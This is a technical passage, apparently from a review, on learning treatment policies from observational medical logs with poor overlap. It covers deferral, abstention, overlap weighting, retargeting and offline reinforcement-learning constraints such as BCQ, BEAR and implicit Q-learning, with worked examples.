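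The second part needs neither overlap nor the assumption of no confounding, because it is the average outcome of what doctors actually did. The different ways of handling the kidney patients give different values for B in the hospital log:

| Approach | Kidney patients | Estimated recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trim | Left out | 0.75, for the other 200 patients |
| Clip | Outcome model's guess of 0.5 on B | 0.67, for all 300 |
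| Defer | Doctors keep giving A, and 40% recover | 0.63, for all 300 |

The estimate for deferring is the lowest, but it's the only one that covers all 300 patients without guessing how kidney patients would do on B. It depends on doctors behaving as before. Gutman and colleagues warn that a recommendation system may change how doctors treat patients, including in decisions it wasn't built for. For example, doctors might take the lack of a recommendation as a sign that either drug is fine.

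### Deferring for lack of data or lack of a clear winner

Gutman and colleagues recommend starting with a decision that has few options, happens at a definite time and lacks clear guidelines, since guidelines leave gaps in the log. The developer then fits a propensity model and an effect model, and defers for any patient who meets either of two conditions:

$$\hat e(x) < \eta_l \ \text{ or }\ \hat e(x) > \eta_h; \qquad\qquad 0 \in \big[\hat\tau_{\text{low}}(x),\, \hat\tau_{\text{high}}(x)\big].$$

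The first condition, an extreme propensity, identifies patients for whom the log lacks data on one of the treatments. The second applies when the range of plausible effects includes zero, so either treatment could be better. The range can allow for sampling error, a chosen amount of hidden confounding, or both. If the treatments work about equally well, a patient can meet the second condition even when the log has plenty of data on both.

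They tried this on patients hospitalized with acute heart failure whose kidneys had begun to fail. Diuretics relieve the congestion caused by a weak heart but can strain the kidneys, and there is no clear guideline for adjusting the dose. The two options were to lower the dose, or to maintain or raise it. The log had 2,157 hospital stays with about 200 variables each, and the outcome was how far a blood marker of kidney function returned to its level on admission.

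Overlap held for estimated propensities between 0.21 and 0.90, a stricter lower limit than under the 0.1 rule and the same upper limit. The article gives two different counts of the stays within this range, 461 and 481 of the 530 test stays. The second condition removed 139 more, even though the researchers ignored sampling error and allowed for only a little hidden confounding. Together, the two conditions deferred 35% to 39% of the test stays, depending on the count.

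The main results use only the first condition. They show the estimated average return to the admission level, where higher is better:

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned policy (ridge regression) | 45.8% | 43.8% |
| Second best (boosted trees) | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Worst learned policy (Bayesian trees) | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Lower the dose for everyone | 37.6% | 41.6% |
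| Maintain or raise it for everyone | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Doctors | 22.1% | 22.1% |

The ridge policy beat the doctors in 9,972 of 10,000 resamples of the test set. It beat the policy of lowering everyone's dose in only 8,058, which isn't statistically significant. Most of the apparent gain could therefore come from lowering every patient's dose. The learned policies also differ widely, and picking the best of six after seeing their test scores brings back the selection problem.

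A second outcome gives some support for tailoring the dose. Compared with current care, the estimated rate of readmission for heart failure within 30 days was lower under the boosted-tree policy and higher under a policy of lowering everyone's dose. Gutman and colleagues caution that patients who died within that time couldn't be readmitted, which may distort this comparison.

They also checked their evaluation method by simulating outcomes for the real patients, so they knew each policy's true value. The doubly robust estimates were close to the truth. Weighting sometimes failed badly. For a policy based on a majority vote among several models, it estimated −0.80 when the true value was −0.34, on a scale where lower is better. The simulation supports the evaluation inside the overlap range but didn't include patients outside it.

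### Abstaining where good policies disagree

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rewards the learner for abstaining and doesn't look for gaps in the log. The reward is the average of the two treatments' outcomes plus a small bonus $p$. Choosing the better treatment beats that average by half the difference between the treatments, so abstaining is better when the difference is less than $2p$. With a bonus of 0.02, the learner should abstain if the recovery rates differ by less than four percentage points.

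The algorithm doesn't need to estimate that difference for each patient. It starts from a fixed class of policies, such as all decision trees with three levels, and works as follows:

1. Split the log in half. On the first half, find the policy with the highest estimated value.
2. Collect every policy whose estimated value is too close to the best one's for the data to separate them. The permitted gap is smaller for policies that rarely differ from the best one.
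3. Change each of these policies so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. On the second half, pick the changed policy with the highest estimated value, counting the bonus.

With known propensities that all lie between $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$, the value of the result, including bonuses, falls short of the best policy in the class by at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\log(n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{p\,n\,\kappa^2},$$

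with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d$ measures the complexity of the class. A hundred times more data shrinks this bound by a factor of nearly 100, whereas the usual guarantee for policy learning would shrink by a factor of about ten. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, though. If the bonus no longer counts and the system picks a treatment at random whenever it abstains, only the usual guarantee remains. A doubly robust version handles unknown propensities if the outcome and propensity models are accurate enough.

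The bonus can also be interpreted as an allowance for changes in outcomes since the log ended, which may help developers choose its size. If abstaining means choosing at random, and outcomes have shifted by up to some average amount, then maximising the worst-case value is equivalent to learning with a bonus of half that amount.

To make the policy usable, Sawarni and colleagues replace each abstention with the existing policy's choice. They try several bonuses from 0 to 0.20 and adopt the first policy that beats the existing one with 95% confidence on held-out data, after correcting for the number of attempts. If none does, they keep the existing policy. In more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, this procedure chose a worse policy at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more cases, it found larger and more frequent improvements than the alternatives did, but applying the same test to an ordinary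 learned policy worked better with 500 or fewer.

The guarantee assumes overlap, and its bound becomes 100 times larger if $\kappa$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The hospital log has no overlap for the kidney patients, so the algorithm could fail to abstain for them. With plain weighting, B scores 0 for these patients because nobody got it, and A scores 0.4, so in a large log every near-best policy would give them A. With doubly robust estimates based on the additive model, B scores 0.5, and every near-best policy would give them B. The policies would agree in both cases, so the algorithm would recommend a treatment.

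When good policies disagree, it suggests that the treatments are about equally good or that the log is too small to tell them apart. Detecting a missing treatment requires a separate check, such as the propensity limits of Gutman and colleagues.

### Describing the retained patients

A propensity cutoff produces a list of kept and dropped cases, but a doctor can't tell from that list whether the results apply to the next patient. For a clinical trial, the doctor can check the published eligibility criteria. In *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2020) aim to provide similar criteria for studies based on records.

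A propensity model can't do this alone, because it returns a number for any input. If a hospital treats only adults, its model might give a six-year-old a propensity of 0.5 for each drug, although the log contains no children. The method, OverRule, therefore looks for patients who resemble those in the log and who also could have received either treatment. It has three steps:

1. Generate artificial patients spread evenly over all possible combinations of values. Find a short rule that covers a required share of the real patients and as few artificial ones as possible.
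2. Fit a propensity model to the real patients covered by that rule, and mark those for whom every treatment's propensity exceeds a cutoff.
3. Find a second short rule that covers a required share of the marked patients and as few of the others as possible.

A new patient belongs to the overlap region if both rules hold. Each rule combines simple conditions with "and" and "or", and the method penalises each extra clause and condition to keep the rules short. For the hospital log, the second rule might be "mild infection or severe infection", which leaves out kidney failure. A medical practitioner who tried the method found two separate rules easier to understand than one that combined both tasks.

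In several real applications, short rules were often about as accurate as uninterpretable models of the overlap region. These applications included opioid prescriptions after surgery, where medical professionals assessed the rules in a user study, and policies for prescribing antibiotics. To evaluate a policy, Oberst and colleagues require a high enough propensity only for the treatments that the policy might give. Kidney patients therefore stay in the region if the policy keeps them on A, because the log has 100 such patients on A. Crump's rule would drop them because it is designed for comparing both drugs.

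The second rule learns from the propensity model's output, so it repeats the model's mistakes. With the logistic regression from the Zivich example and a cutoff of 5%, OverRule would mark a group as having overlap even though everyone in it took the same action, and could produce a readable rule that includes that group. Readable rules make such errors easier to catch, because a doctor can object that nobody gives B to those patients. They are also simple enough for software to check each new patient against them and raise an alert in real time.

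### Do the dropped patients need guidance most?

Trimming and deferral can leave the system with no recommendation for the sickest patients or those with unusual combinations of illnesses, for whom doctors might most want advice. Gutman and colleagues reply that doctors typically don't need a model for patients with extreme propensities, because they consistently choose the same treatment for them. When doctors are unsure, similar patients tend to get different treatments, which creates overlap.

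The argument for deferring to the doctors is convincing for the kidney patients if the doctors avoid B because they know it is dangerous. It is less convincing if they avoid B out of habit. The log would be the same in both cases, and deferring would preserve the habit even if it were a bad one.

Extreme propensities don't always mean that doctors find a case easy. They can also arise from many weak predictors, as in the earlier example with 100 traits. Gutman and colleagues suggest describing the deferred patients with a small decision tree, then asking clinicians whether treatment for those patients is clear-cut. They also recommend checking whether vulnerable groups are over-represented among patients with extreme propensities.

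Their reply doesn't cover patients whom the system refers to a doctor because the range of plausible effects includes both benefit and harm. Doctors may be unsure about these patients too. If the treatments are equivalent, leaving the choice to the doctor loses little. But when the range is wide, one treatment may be much better than the other, and the patient then gets no help from the system with an important choice.

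Deferral also removes many of the recommendations that would change practice. In the OVISS study, a strict cutoff could drop many of the patients on low doses of norepinephrine and leave a policy much closer to current care.

If a system recommended early vasopressin to them anyway, the log couldn't support that advice. A trial could settle the question for such patients, and a readable description of the dropped group would help researchers decide whom to enrol. For the kidney patients, doctors would first have to explain why they never prescribe B, since a good reason would also rule out a trial.

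## Weighting cases by their overlap

Overlap weighting replaces trimming's sharp cutoff with weights that change gradually. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) weights each patient by the propensity of the treatment they did not get. If $e(x)$ is again the propensity of drug B, a patient on B gets the weight $1-e(x)$ and a patient on A gets $e(x)$.

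### The tilt towards undecided cases

Let $f(x)$ be the share of patients with context $x$. A share $f(x)\,e(x)$ of all patients have that context and got B, and a share $f(x)\,(1-e(x))$ have it and got A. The weights make the two equal:

$$f(x)\,e(x)\times\big(1-e(x)\big) \;=\; f(x)\,\big(1-e(x)\big)\times e(x).$$

After weighting, both groups have the same mix of contexts, so recorded differences between the patients can't explain a difference in outcomes. This shared mix is the hospital's original mix reweighted by $e(x)(1-e(x))$, which is largest when doctors split evenly between the drugs and falls to zero as the propensity approaches 0 or 1.

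For any tilt function $h(x)$, weighting cases in B by $h(x)/e(x)$ and cases in A by $h(x)/(1-e(x))$ balances the two groups. Setting $h(x)=1$ gives inverse propensity weights, which keep the original mix of cases but grow without limit as the propensity approaches 0. Setting $h(x)=e(x)(1-e(x))$ cancels the denominators, so every weight lies between 0 and 1. Trimming sets $h(x)$ to 1 inside the cutoffs and 0 outside.

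In the three-group example from the previous section, with 100 patients per group, the weights are:

| Propensity of B | Expected patients on B | Inverse propensity weight on B | Overlap weight on B | Overlap weight on A | Group's share of the total overlap weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3% |

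The one patient on B in the 0.01 group gets a third of the total weight for patients on B under inverse propensity weighting, and 3% under overlap weighting. B's effects in the three groups were +10, +4 and −20 percentage points, so the overlap-weighted effect is +7.6. Trimming gave +7, and the average effect over all 300 patients is −2.

### When the variance is lowest

Suppose outcomes have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every context and under both drugs. In a large log of $n$ cases, the variance of the estimated effect under a tilt $h$ is about

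$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big(h^2/(e(1-e))\big)}{\big(\mathbb{E}\,h\big)^2} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\mathbb{E}\big(e(1-e)\big)}.$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality only if $h$ is proportional to $e(1-e)$. Overlap weights therefore have the lowest variance of any weights that balance the groups. In the example, they give a standard error of 8.5 points, compared with 9.7 after trimming and 18 with inverse propensity weights on all three groups.

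Like Crump's formula, this formula covers only the patients in the log. Its equal-variance condition also rarely holds for yes-or-no outcomes, since the variance is 0.25 when the recovery rate is 0.5 but 0.09 when the rate is 0.9. Li and colleagues expect the weights to remain efficient if the variances differ only moderately.

### Exact balance

If the propensities come from a logistic regression, overlap weights make the average of every variable in the regression exactly equal in the two groups. Write $z_i=1$ for a patient on B and 0 for a patient on A. Fitting the regression by maximum likelihood forces its errors to cancel for each variable $x_k$:

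$$\sum_i x_{ik}\,(z_i-\hat e_i)=0.$$

Splitting each term into patients on B and patients on A gives

$$\sum_i x_{ik}\,z_i\,(1-\hat e_i)=\sum_i x_{ik}\,(1-z_i)\,\hat e_i.$$

The left side is the overlap-weighted total of the variable among patients on B, and the right side is the same total among patients on A. The regression's constant term is a variable that equals 1 for every patient, so the weights also have the same total in both groups. Dividing each group's weighted total by its total weight therefore gives equal weighted means.

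None of these steps requires the regression to be correct. Even a badly wrong model will balance the means exactly, so comparing them can't expose the error. In the example from Zivich and colleagues, where all 15 people in one group took the action, the logistic regression estimated their chance of not taking it at 6%. Each of them would get a weight of 0.06, even though nobody like them went without the action, and the averages of both background variables would still match. Li and colleagues advise adding interactions and powers of the variables to the regression. In this example, an interaction between the two background variables would reveal the gap.

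### Two applications

Li and colleagues applied overlap weights to data on 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter placed in the heart to measure its function. They estimated that 30-day survival was 6.5 percentage points lower with the catheter (standard error 1.3). With inverse propensity weights, the estimate was 5.9 points lower (standard error 2.5).

The difference was larger in a comparison of White and Asian adults with similar characteristics, using data from a survey of US health spending. Under inverse propensity weighting, one Asian woman with a very high body mass index accounted for almost a third of the total weight of the 1,446 Asian respondents. Under overlap weighting, no respondent's share exceeded 0.1%. The estimated spending gap was \$1,274 with overlap weights and \$2,253 with inverse propensity weights, and the second estimate had a standard error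 three times as large.

The trimmed estimate of the gap between White and Hispanic adults depended heavily on the cutoff. It was \$611 with a cutoff of 0.01, \$1,326 with 0.05 and \$1,171 with 0.1. Overlap weighting has no cutoff and gave \$1,264, but that figure describes the overlap population, so it isn't a better estimate of the gap for all respondents.

The review *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing a table of the weighted patients' characteristics, much as a trial report describes its participants. It also recommends overlap weighting as a second analysis even when the main one uses inverse propensity weights. A large difference between the two results, such as +7.6 and −2 in the three-group example, suggests poor overlap combined with effects that vary between patients.

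The review argues that the overlap population is worth studying in its own right, because evidence is most useful for patients who could plausibly get either treatment. This is persuasive for a doctor who is undecided about such a patient, but a developer needs a rule for every patient who arrives.

### From an effect to a policy

Changing the mix of patients changes an average effect, but it doesn't change which drug is best for a given patient. Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, uses this fact to train policies on a reweighted population, which he calls retargeting. If $q(x,a)$ is the true average outcome of action $a$ in context $x$, the learner maximises an estimate of

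$$V_w(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big(w(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big).$$

If the policy class includes a policy that takes the best action in every context, that policy maximises the weighted average for any positive weights, because it does best in each context separately. The developer can then choose the weights that make the objective easiest to estimate. Kallus looks for the weights that minimise variance under the worst-case policy. With two actions and equal outcome variances, these are again $w(x)\propto e(x)(1-e(x))$. In practice, the developer multiplies each patient's term in the weighting or doubly robust estimate by $w(x)$.

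Suppose B raised recovery by 10 points in all three groups and the hospital had to pick one drug for everybody. If the estimation errors are roughly normal, a learner would pick B about 71% of the time with inverse propensity weights and 88% of the time with overlap weights. The few patients on B in the 0.01 group add a lot of noise to the inverse propensity estimate but little to the overlap-weighted one.

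This advantage depends on the policy having to treat different groups alike. If the policy can choose a drug for each group separately, the learner picks the drug with the higher estimate there, and multiplying both estimates by the same weight doesn't change that choice. Retargeting helps with simpler policy classes, such as linear rules or small decision trees, because noise from one group can otherwise shift the rule for all the others.

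### When the class leaves out the best policy

With the original effects of +10, +4 and −20 points, the best policy gives B to the first two groups and A to the 0.01 group. The table compares three policies by their gain over giving everyone A:

| Policy | Average over all patients | Overlap-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| B for everyone | −2.0 | +7.6 |
| B except in the 0.01 group | +4.7 | +8.2 |

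If the class contains all three policies, both averages are highest for the last one. If the hospital must use one drug for everybody, the true average is higher for A, but the overlap-weighted average is higher for B. More data wouldn't correct this, because the overlap-weighted objective ranks A and B in the wrong order.

Kallus suggests shrinking the weights towards equality when this is a concern. With two actions, the padded weights are

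$$w(x)\propto\frac{4e(x)(1-e(x))}{c+4e(x)(1-e(x))},$$

where $c=0$ weights all patients equally and a very large $c$ gives the overlap weights. At $c=0.1$, the 0.01 group's share rises from 3% to 14%, but B for everyone still appears to gain 3.3 points. At $c=0.01$, it correctly appears harmful. A developer couldn't choose between these values from the log, which has about one patient on B in the group that matters.

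In Kallus's simulations with linear policies, retargeting cut the shortfall from the best policy by about a factor of ten when that policy was itself linear. When it wasn't, retargeting still helped at moderate sample sizes. In very large samples, the retargeted learners stopped improving, and the ordinary doubly robust learner did slightly better than they did.

He also used a French trial of job counselling with 43,977 participants and three options: standard services, a public programme or a private one. To create uneven overlap, he removed people from the training data so that, depending on their characteristics, those in one arm were six times as likely to remain as those in the other two. Retargeting raised the average value of the learned policies by 70% for the doubly robust learner and 27% for plain weighting. It made no difference to a learner that relied only on an outcome model,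 which did badly with or without it.

This evidence is stronger than most in this field because the held-out participants came from the original trial, with known propensities and their original mix of characteristics. But a sixfold difference in retention is mild compared with a propensity of 0.01, so the result provides little evidence about severe gaps in overlap.

Kallus concludes that retargeting is generally a safe choice, partly because the people a policy serves will differ from those in the log anyway. However, a hospital's future patients won't necessarily resemble the overlap population. If the hospital keeps admitting as many patients from the 0.01 group as before, a policy trained mostly on the other two groups could harm those patients.

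### More than two actions

Li and Li (2018), in *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments*, extend overlap weights to any number of actions. The tilt and the weight of a patient who got action $a$ are

$$h(x)=\Big(\sum_{a'}\frac{1}{b(a'\mid x)}\Big)^{-1},\qquad w_a(x)=\frac{h(x)}{b(a\mid x)}.$$

With two actions, $h(x)$ reduces to $e(x)(1-e(x))$. The weights still lie between 0 and 1, and when outcome variances are equal, they minimise the total variance of all pairwise comparisons between actions. Kallus's retargeting weights for several actions also shrink as the sum of inverse propensities grows.

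A single rare action can therefore remove most of a context's weight. If doctors use three drugs equally often for one type of patient, the sum is 9. If they split almost evenly between two drugs for another type and use the third 1% of the time, the sum is about 104, so these patients get roughly a twelfth of the weight of the first type. The log may contain plenty of evidence for choosing between the two common drugs, but it would have little effect on the learned policy.

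Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky warn that the region where all the actions overlap may be small or empty even when each pair of actions overlaps well. This is likely with the 25 dose combinations in the sepsis studies, since doctors regularly use only a few of them in any one patient state.

### Patients with little or no weight

In the original hospital log, the kidney patients have a propensity of zero for B, so their overlap weight is also zero. "B for everyone" and "B except in kidney failure" therefore have the same weighted value. The argument that the best policy stays best doesn't apply, because it requires every weight to be positive. The drug the kidney patients get depends on how the software breaks ties, or on which rule fits the other patients most simply.

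Overlap weights reduce the influence of patients outside the overlap region on training, but they don't limit how the policy treats those patients afterwards. A decision tree that learns "give B if the infection is mild or severe" will give B to a kidney patient with a severe infection, unless it has a separate branch for kidney failure. A developer who uses overlap weights still needs a rule for patients outside the overlap region, such as deferring to the doctor.

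The table that Lu and colleagues recommend can show which kinds of patients got little weight in training. But it contains averages, so a doctor can't use it to judge whether the log supports the recommendation for a particular patient.

### Shifting the doctors' propensities

Another approach builds the doctors' habits into the policy. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2024), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, consider policies that make B more or less likely than it is now, instead of choosing a drug outright. The policy gives B with probability

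$$d(x)=\frac{\delta(x)\,e(x)}{\delta(x)\,e(x)+1-e(x)}.$$

This multiplies the odds of B by $\delta(x)$, which the learner chooses for each context. If doctors never give B to a type of patient, then $e(x)=0$ and $d(x)=0$, so the policy never gives it either. If they always give B, the policy does too. The value of such a policy therefore depends only on outcomes that the log can contain.

The importance weights also stay limited when overlap is weak. They are

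$$\frac{d(x)}{e(x)}=\frac{\delta(x)}{\delta(x)e(x)+1-e(x)}\ \text{ on B},\qquad \frac{1-d(x)}{1-e(x)}=\frac{1}{\delta(x)e(x)+1-e(x)}\ \text{ on A}.$$

The denominator always lies between 1 and $\delta(x)$, so no weight exceeds the larger of $\delta(x)$ and $1/\delta(x)$. Here is what happens if a policy triples the odds of B for everyone in the three-group example:

| Propensity of B now | Probability after tripling the odds | Weight of a patient on B | Change in recovery, in points | Change if everyone got B |
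|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.9 | −0.4 | −19.8 |

Tripling the odds of B lowers recovery in the 0.01 group, but only slightly because B remains rare there. Over all three groups, it raises recovery by 0.9 points, whereas giving everyone B would lower it by 3.7. This cautious change misses some of the possible gain, since the best policy would raise recovery by 2.9 points.

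Zhao and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 1,000 training cases, in which half the propensities were below 0.06. The policies had to treat two social groups at nearly equal rates. Over 100 runs, shifted policies did best when the learner estimated their value with an outcome model, either alone or combined with propensities. These policies clearly beat ordinary policies learned by regression, weighting or doubly robust estimation. Learning shifted policies by weighting alone gave results that varied widely.

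The shifted policies also did better on hospital records of people with diabetes, although the researchers simulated the outcomes. When overlap was good and there was no fairness requirement, the two kinds of policy performed about equally well.

The fairness requirement complicates the comparison under weak overlap. The ordinary policies had to give each person a definite yes or no, while the shifted policies could adjust probabilities, which may make equal treatment rates easier to reach. Zhao and colleagues didn't report a test with weak overlap and no fairness requirement, so it's unclear how much of the shifted policies' advantage came from avoiding gaps in the log.

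The protection also depends on keeping $\delta(x)$ moderate. The theory assumes that $\delta(x)$ is bounded, but the policy class used in the experiments had no bound. If $\delta(x)$ reached 1,000, a propensity of 0.01 would become a probability of 0.91, and a patient on B would have a weight of 91.

Finally, the policy needs an estimated propensity for every new patient, so errors in the propensity model directly affect treatment. If a logistic regression gave the kidney patients a 6% propensity for B, a policy that tripled the odds would give B to 16% of them, even though no doctor in the log gave it to any of them.

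## Restricting the policy to actions people took

Developers can limit the policy to actions that people took in similar cases, instead of reweighting the log. In the hospital log, this would keep the kidney patients on drug A. The hard part is deciding what counts as an action that people took.

### Frequencies, support and logged actions

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual limits on a policy's actions into density, support and sample constraints. A density constraint requires the policy to choose each action about as often as people did. A support constraint lets the policy choose any action that people took often, and choose it every time. A sample constraint lets the policy choose any action in the log, even if it appears only once.

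The choice matters most when people usually decided badly. Suppose a log holds 1,000 similar patients and four possible drugs:

| Drug | Patients | Recorded recovery | True recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 850 | 40% | 40% |
| D | 140 | 70% | 70% |
| E | 10 | 80% | 50% |
| F | 0 | none, but the outcome model predicts 90% | 30% |

The doctors' habits give a true recovery rate of 44%. Here is what a learner does if it maximises estimated recovery under each rule:

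| Rule | Learned policy | Expected recovery | True recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | F for everyone | 90% | 30% |
| Density: stay within 0.08 of the doctors' frequencies | C 69%, D 28%, E 3% | 49% | 49% |
| Support: propensity of at least 5% | D for everyone | 70% | 70% |
| Sample: any drug in the log | E for everyone | 80% | 50% |

The density rule uses the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

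$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{b(a\mid x)}.$$

The limit on the ratio rules out drug F, because the ratio would be infinite. But it also keeps most patients on C, although 140 cases show that D works better. More data wouldn't help, because the limit depends on how often doctors chose D, not on how much is known about it. The support rule uses the frequencies only to decide which drugs are eligible, so the policy can stop prescribing C entirely.

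Mao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the total variation distance between the two policies (half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities) is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, then

$$V(\pi)\;\le\;V(b)+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. The bound is loose for long sequences. With $\gamma=0.95$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 20, yet a distance of only 0.025 already permits a gain of 20. It shows that some ceiling exists, but not that the ceiling is low in practice.

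### A filter built from the doctors' choices

BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm for learning from a fixed log, trains a generative model to imitate the logged actions. For each state it draws $n$ actions from this model, shifts each one by at most $\Phi$ to raise the critic's value estimate, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The Bellman targets use the same procedure, so the critic's errors about unfamiliar actions are less likely to spread. BCQ is plain imitation when $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, and becomes ordinary unconstrained learning when both are large.

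In the idealised version, the best policy that uses only logged state–action pairs is guaranteed to do at least as well as the people in the log from any state they visited, provided that each action always has the same result and the log consists of complete sequences. In the two-state problem described earlier, where an unconstrained learner took the rewarded action everywhere, this restriction recovers the perfect behaviour in the log. The guarantee doesn't cover medicine, where the same drug can cure one patient and fail to cure another. E's record is misleading even though E is a logged action.

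In every test on the simulated robots, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had gathered the data. One test used 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this expert, while imitation and standard reinforcement learning did poorly.

When there are only a few possible actions, developers can replace the sampling with a threshold. In their Atari study, Fujimoto and colleagues allowed an action only if

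$$\frac{\hat b(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\hat b(a'\mid s)}>t.$$

Setting $t=0$ removes the constraint, and $t=1$ gives imitation. The BCQ experiments used 0.3. A relative threshold adapts to the number of options. If doctors split evenly among 25 treatments, each has a propensity of only 4%, but all of them pass because each ratio is 1. In the four-drug log, D's propensity divided by C's is 0.14 / 0.85, or 0.16. A threshold of 0.3 would leave only C, and BCQ would copy the doctors' usual mistake.

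BCQ beat every other method in all nine Atari games, but in most of them it only matched the agent that had produced the data, playing without its random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the result as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning.

### Matching support instead of frequency

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) argues that BCQ stays too close to the frequencies in the log. If people chose almost at random, a policy that must resemble them will also act almost at random, even when the log contains ample evidence about which actions work. The paper's algorithm, BEAR, aims to choose from $\Pi_\epsilon$, the set of all policies that never take an action with propensity below $\epsilon$.

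They show what the choice of $\epsilon$ trades off. For a set of allowed policies $\Pi$, the learned policy's shortfall from the best possible one is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\Big).$$

Here $\bar\delta$ measures the critic's error in each round of fitting, and $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the states reached by the allowed policies can differ from those in the log. $\alpha(\Pi)$ is the largest loss the constraint can cause in a single decision by excluding the best action. Raising $\epsilon$ lowers the bound on $C$ but tends to raise $\alpha$. With $\gamma=0.95$, the bound is $380\,C\bar\delta+20\,\alpha$, so small critic errors can outweigh a sizeable loss from excluding good actions.

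BEAR can't apply the threshold exactly, because nobody knows the propensities. Instead, it draws a few actions from a model of the log and a few from the policy, and limits the maximum mean discrepancy between the two samples. This measure compares how similar actions are within each sample with how similar they are across the two. When the samples are small, it depends mainly on whether the policy's actions fall in the same range as the logged ones, and much less on how often each occurs. Samples of four actions worked slightly better than samples of ten, which fits that explanation. But small samples can miss actions that people took, so support matching is a useful approximation and not a guarantee. Five decisions drawn from the four-drug log would miss drug D 47% of the time.

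Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on a million steps from a partly trained robot controller, where it beat BCQ by a wide margin. BEAR also learned from random data, on which BCQ did poorly, and from near-optimal data, on which an unconstrained learner failed. Replacing its measure with the KL divergence gave worse results on the partly trained controller's data, even after careful tuning. BEAR's performance sometimes declined during long training runs.

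### Learning values only at logged actions

Both algorithms still use the critic to evaluate actions that a model generated. Implicit Q-learning, introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), trains the critic using logged actions alone. It sets the value of each state to an expectile, a number nearer the top of the range of values for the actions people took there. An average over those actions would give the value of the people's own policy.

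The expectile $m$ of a set of values $q_i$ balances the distances above and below it, with weight $\tau$ on those above:

$$\tau\sum_{q_i>m}(q_i-m)=(1-\tau)\sum_{q_i<m}(m-q_i).$$

At $\tau=0.5$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the largest value. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Fit a state value $V(s)$ to the expectile of the critic's values $Q(s,a)$ over the logged actions.
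2. Fit $Q(s,a)$ to $r+\gamma V(s')$ by ordinary regression, and alternate between these two steps.
3. Train a policy to imitate the logged actions, weighting each one by $\exp\big(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)$.

The separate state value keeps luck in individual outcomes from looking like skill. Suppose a drug cures half of the patients who take it. If a learner took the 0.9 expectile of the outcomes themselves, which are zeros and ones, it would value the drug at 0.9. Step 2 first averages the outcomes to 0.5, and only then does step 1 compare different drugs. Averaging doesn't help much when there are few cases to average, as the four-drug log shows:

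| Expectile $\tau$ | Value of the state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 |

The best well-documented drug, D, is worth 0.70. With $\tau = 0.7$, which *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives as the typical setting, the estimated value is far below 0.70 because so many patients took C. With $\tau = 0.999$, the estimate is too high because of the ten lucky patients on E. The right setting depends on how often doctors chose each drug, so no single value of $\tau$ suits every kind of patient. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting the expectile too high cut the method's total score on a set of benchmark tasks by 16.2%.

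Step 3 brings the frequencies back. If nothing else limits the policy, the policy gives each action a probability proportional to $b(a\mid s)\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$. With $\beta=3$, this is the policy in the density row of the table above. With $\beta=10$, the shares become 20% for C, 67% for D and 13% for E, and the true recovery rate is 61%. A larger $\beta$ moves more patients off C but sends more to E.

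### Actions close to a logged one

A log may contain doses of 450 ml and 550 ml of fluid but never 500 ml, so a policy restricted to logged doses could not choose 500 ml. Mao and colleagues propose a neighbourhood constraint, which permits any action within a small distance of one logged in the same context. POELA instead requires the same action to have been logged for similar patients.

Their algorithm, ANQ, trains an extra model that takes each logged action and proposes a small shift towards a higher estimated value. A penalty $\lambda$ keeps the shifts small. The rest follows implicit Q-learning, except that the expectile and the final imitation step use the shifted actions. ANQ also allows larger shifts for logged actions that did worse than average for their state. Mao and colleagues reason that good actions tend to cluster, while poor ones leave more room for improvement. In a medical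 log, a dose may look poor because doctors gave it to patients sicker than the records show, and ANQ would then search further from it without good reason.

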